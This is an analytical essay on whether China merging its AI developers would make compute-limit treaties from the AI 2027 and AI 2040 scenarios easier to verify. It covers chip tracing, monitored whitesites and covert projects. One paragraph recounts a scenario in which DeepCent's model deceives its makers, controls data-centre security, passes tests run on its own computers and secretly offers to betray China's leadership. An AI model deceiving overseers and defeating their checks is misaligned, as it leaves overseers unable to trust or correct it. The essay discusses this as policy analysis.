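A supermajority is also enough only for this unusual treaty, which the new AI and the military force behind it enforce. An ordinary cap on training would fail if a small minority broke it. In the scenario, about 2.1 million H100-equivalents are still outside the collective in August 2027. A tenth of them, gathered in one place and run at 40% of top speed, would pass 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Even the China of AI 2027 would therefore need ordinary policing of private owners to keep such a cap, and the scenario does not describe any.

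The merger also hurts China by leaving it without an independent developer to check DeepCent's model. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats warn that the model is probably deceiving its makers and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and agree only to run American-designed tests on their own computers, using older models. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans ask how long the suspect model has been in charge of security at China's data centres, and their suspicion proves justified in July, when it secretly offers to betray the Chinese leadership. If China had several independent developers, it could have asked one to examine another's model on computers the suspect had never touched. Because it has only one collective, its compliance with any agreement ultimately depends on whether a single AI is loyal.

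### What Plan A assumes

Plan A, the deal in AI 2040, does not rely on a merger. Astral Codex Ten calls it "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through the size and power use of large data centres and the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where the other side's auditors can inspect them and install monitoring equipment.

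According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country regulates its own companies under this scheme while everyone else checks the results. They estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that later costs would be perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Auditors care about what a chip is doing and little about who owns it, so in that sense the whitesites would work equally well for DeepCent, Alibaba or a city government.

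Plan A assumes that the Chinese state can compel every owner to declare its chips and move them to the whitesites. Astral Codex Ten expects the two countries to trace about 98.5% of existing chips, partly because most are in giant data centres. That is truer of American chips than of Chinese ones. China's known sites are much smaller, and customer records give the wrong address for smuggled chips. A merged project would already have gathered many of the chips, so Plan A's first year would be easier in the China of AI 2027 than in the China that Plan A describes.

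The monitoring technology is not ready either. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one to two years, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly estimates that a government that prioritized the work could have minimal versions in months and sturdier ones in a few years. One method that needs more work is partial re-running, in which inspectors repeat a sample of the calculations a data centre claims to have done and check whether the results match. This catches an operator who reports serving customers while training a model, but only if the inspectors know about the data centre.

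Undeclared data centres need other methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, in four groups: finding covert projects, monitoring declared organisations that could do dangerous work, checking how declared chips are used, and preventing dangerous technology from spreading. All four would be necessary however China's industry was organised, but its structure affects how much effort each needs. With one national project, there is one high-risk organisation to monitor and a strong reason to search for a second, hidden project. If many firms do the work, there are more organisations to monitor, and stopping the spread of methods and weights becomes far more important.

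### Whose covert project?

AI 2040 argues that cheating on Plan A would probably fail. A covert project would have to stay hidden and also progress fast enough, and the scenario, as quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, puts the chance of both at less than 10%. On speed, Astral Codex Ten says that if China had hidden 1.5% of its compute, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and by then the agreement should have served its purpose.

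A passage from the plan's supporting research, quoted by a commenter on *additional research for plan a*, estimates how much compute the Chinese state could secretly obtain if it made a competent effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal. It could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, assuming that the Americans carry out their side of the plan competently. The median estimate before accounting for detection was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all of China had in spring 2026, though the world would have far more chips by the time of the deal.

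Plan A assumes that competing firms do China's lawful AI work while one disciplined state project does the cheating. That is reasonable as a worst case, because the state can protect a hidden site from its own police, supply it with power and silence the neighbours. A company that cheated without permission would have to hide from Beijing as well as Washington, so it would be less likely to succeed.

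But there could be more than one such company. If ten independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%, almost the same as for a single attempt with a 10% chance. The published figure doesn't cover this, or the case Kokotajlo himself raises, in which Beijing is sincere but has lost track of its chips.

Astral Codex Ten treats the hidden 1.5% as a share of China's chips, while the research passage gives a share of the world's. China had about 9% of the world's compute in early 2026, so 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 15% of China's, a much larger share for Beijing to hide from Washington.

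Plan A's openness helps a covert project in one respect, because developers must publish their research and a hidden laboratory can read the latest methods. Plan A responds, in the discussion under *additional research for plan a*, that methods spread to covert projects but chips don't. It therefore lets the lawful projects' compute grow and holds back progress in methods, so that the hidden laboratory falls further and further behind. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's forum announcement describes how this could fail. If somebody discovered a method so efficient that superintelligence needed few chips, and both governments knew about it, each could run it in secret, and neither could be sure that the other had not. Either government would be better placed than any company to run it secretly, however it had organised its industry.

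Beijing might also cheat even if it would probably fail. The same reader who quotes the 10% figure objects that slowing America down is itself worth something to China. Beijing could sign, run a covert project that probably fails, and still be better off than if the race had continued. The risk of discovery could deter it, since exposure might end the deal and restart a race that China was losing. That deterrent seems much weaker if the project is small and well hidden than if it is likely to be exposed.

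Estimates about covert projects are rough. *Additional research for plan a* reports that team members had different intuitions about them and remain very uncertain. One author adds in the discussion that such projects would be much more worrying if the deal began when AI was already speeding up its own development.

### What stays the same under either structure

Some obstacles to an agreement would remain however China organised its developers. The American president's refusal in AI 2027 is the clearest example. Even if China could enforce any limit perfectly, it would have nobody to sign with, so the scenario would reach the same point in November 2027 whether China had one DeepCent or eight.

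Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also doubts that any scheme can remove the need for trust. The two sides would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and each would have to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy. A merger would reduce the number of declarations, but all of these kinds of trust would still be necessary.

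The difficulty of reaching an agreement also depends on what it limits. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules for mobile AI devices to face severe political difficulty in sensitive fields such as weapons. An army would resist letting foreigners inspect its drones whether a state laboratory or a private firm had trained the software. Large data centres are easier to reach an agreement on in both cases, and Harack thinks research done now could lower the cost and security risks of inspecting them.

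American regulation could slow Chinese AI developers for a while with little enforcement by Beijing. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he reasons that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing one slows the other. Chinese developers would presumably keep some momentum of their own, though, and a long American pause would give them time to catch up.

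The United States would also have to keep its side of any bargain, and it has several competing developers of its own. If the invented figure of 0.83 applied to both countries independently, the limit would hold in both with probability 0.69. Replacing China's eight firms with one perfectly obedient project would raise that to 0.75.
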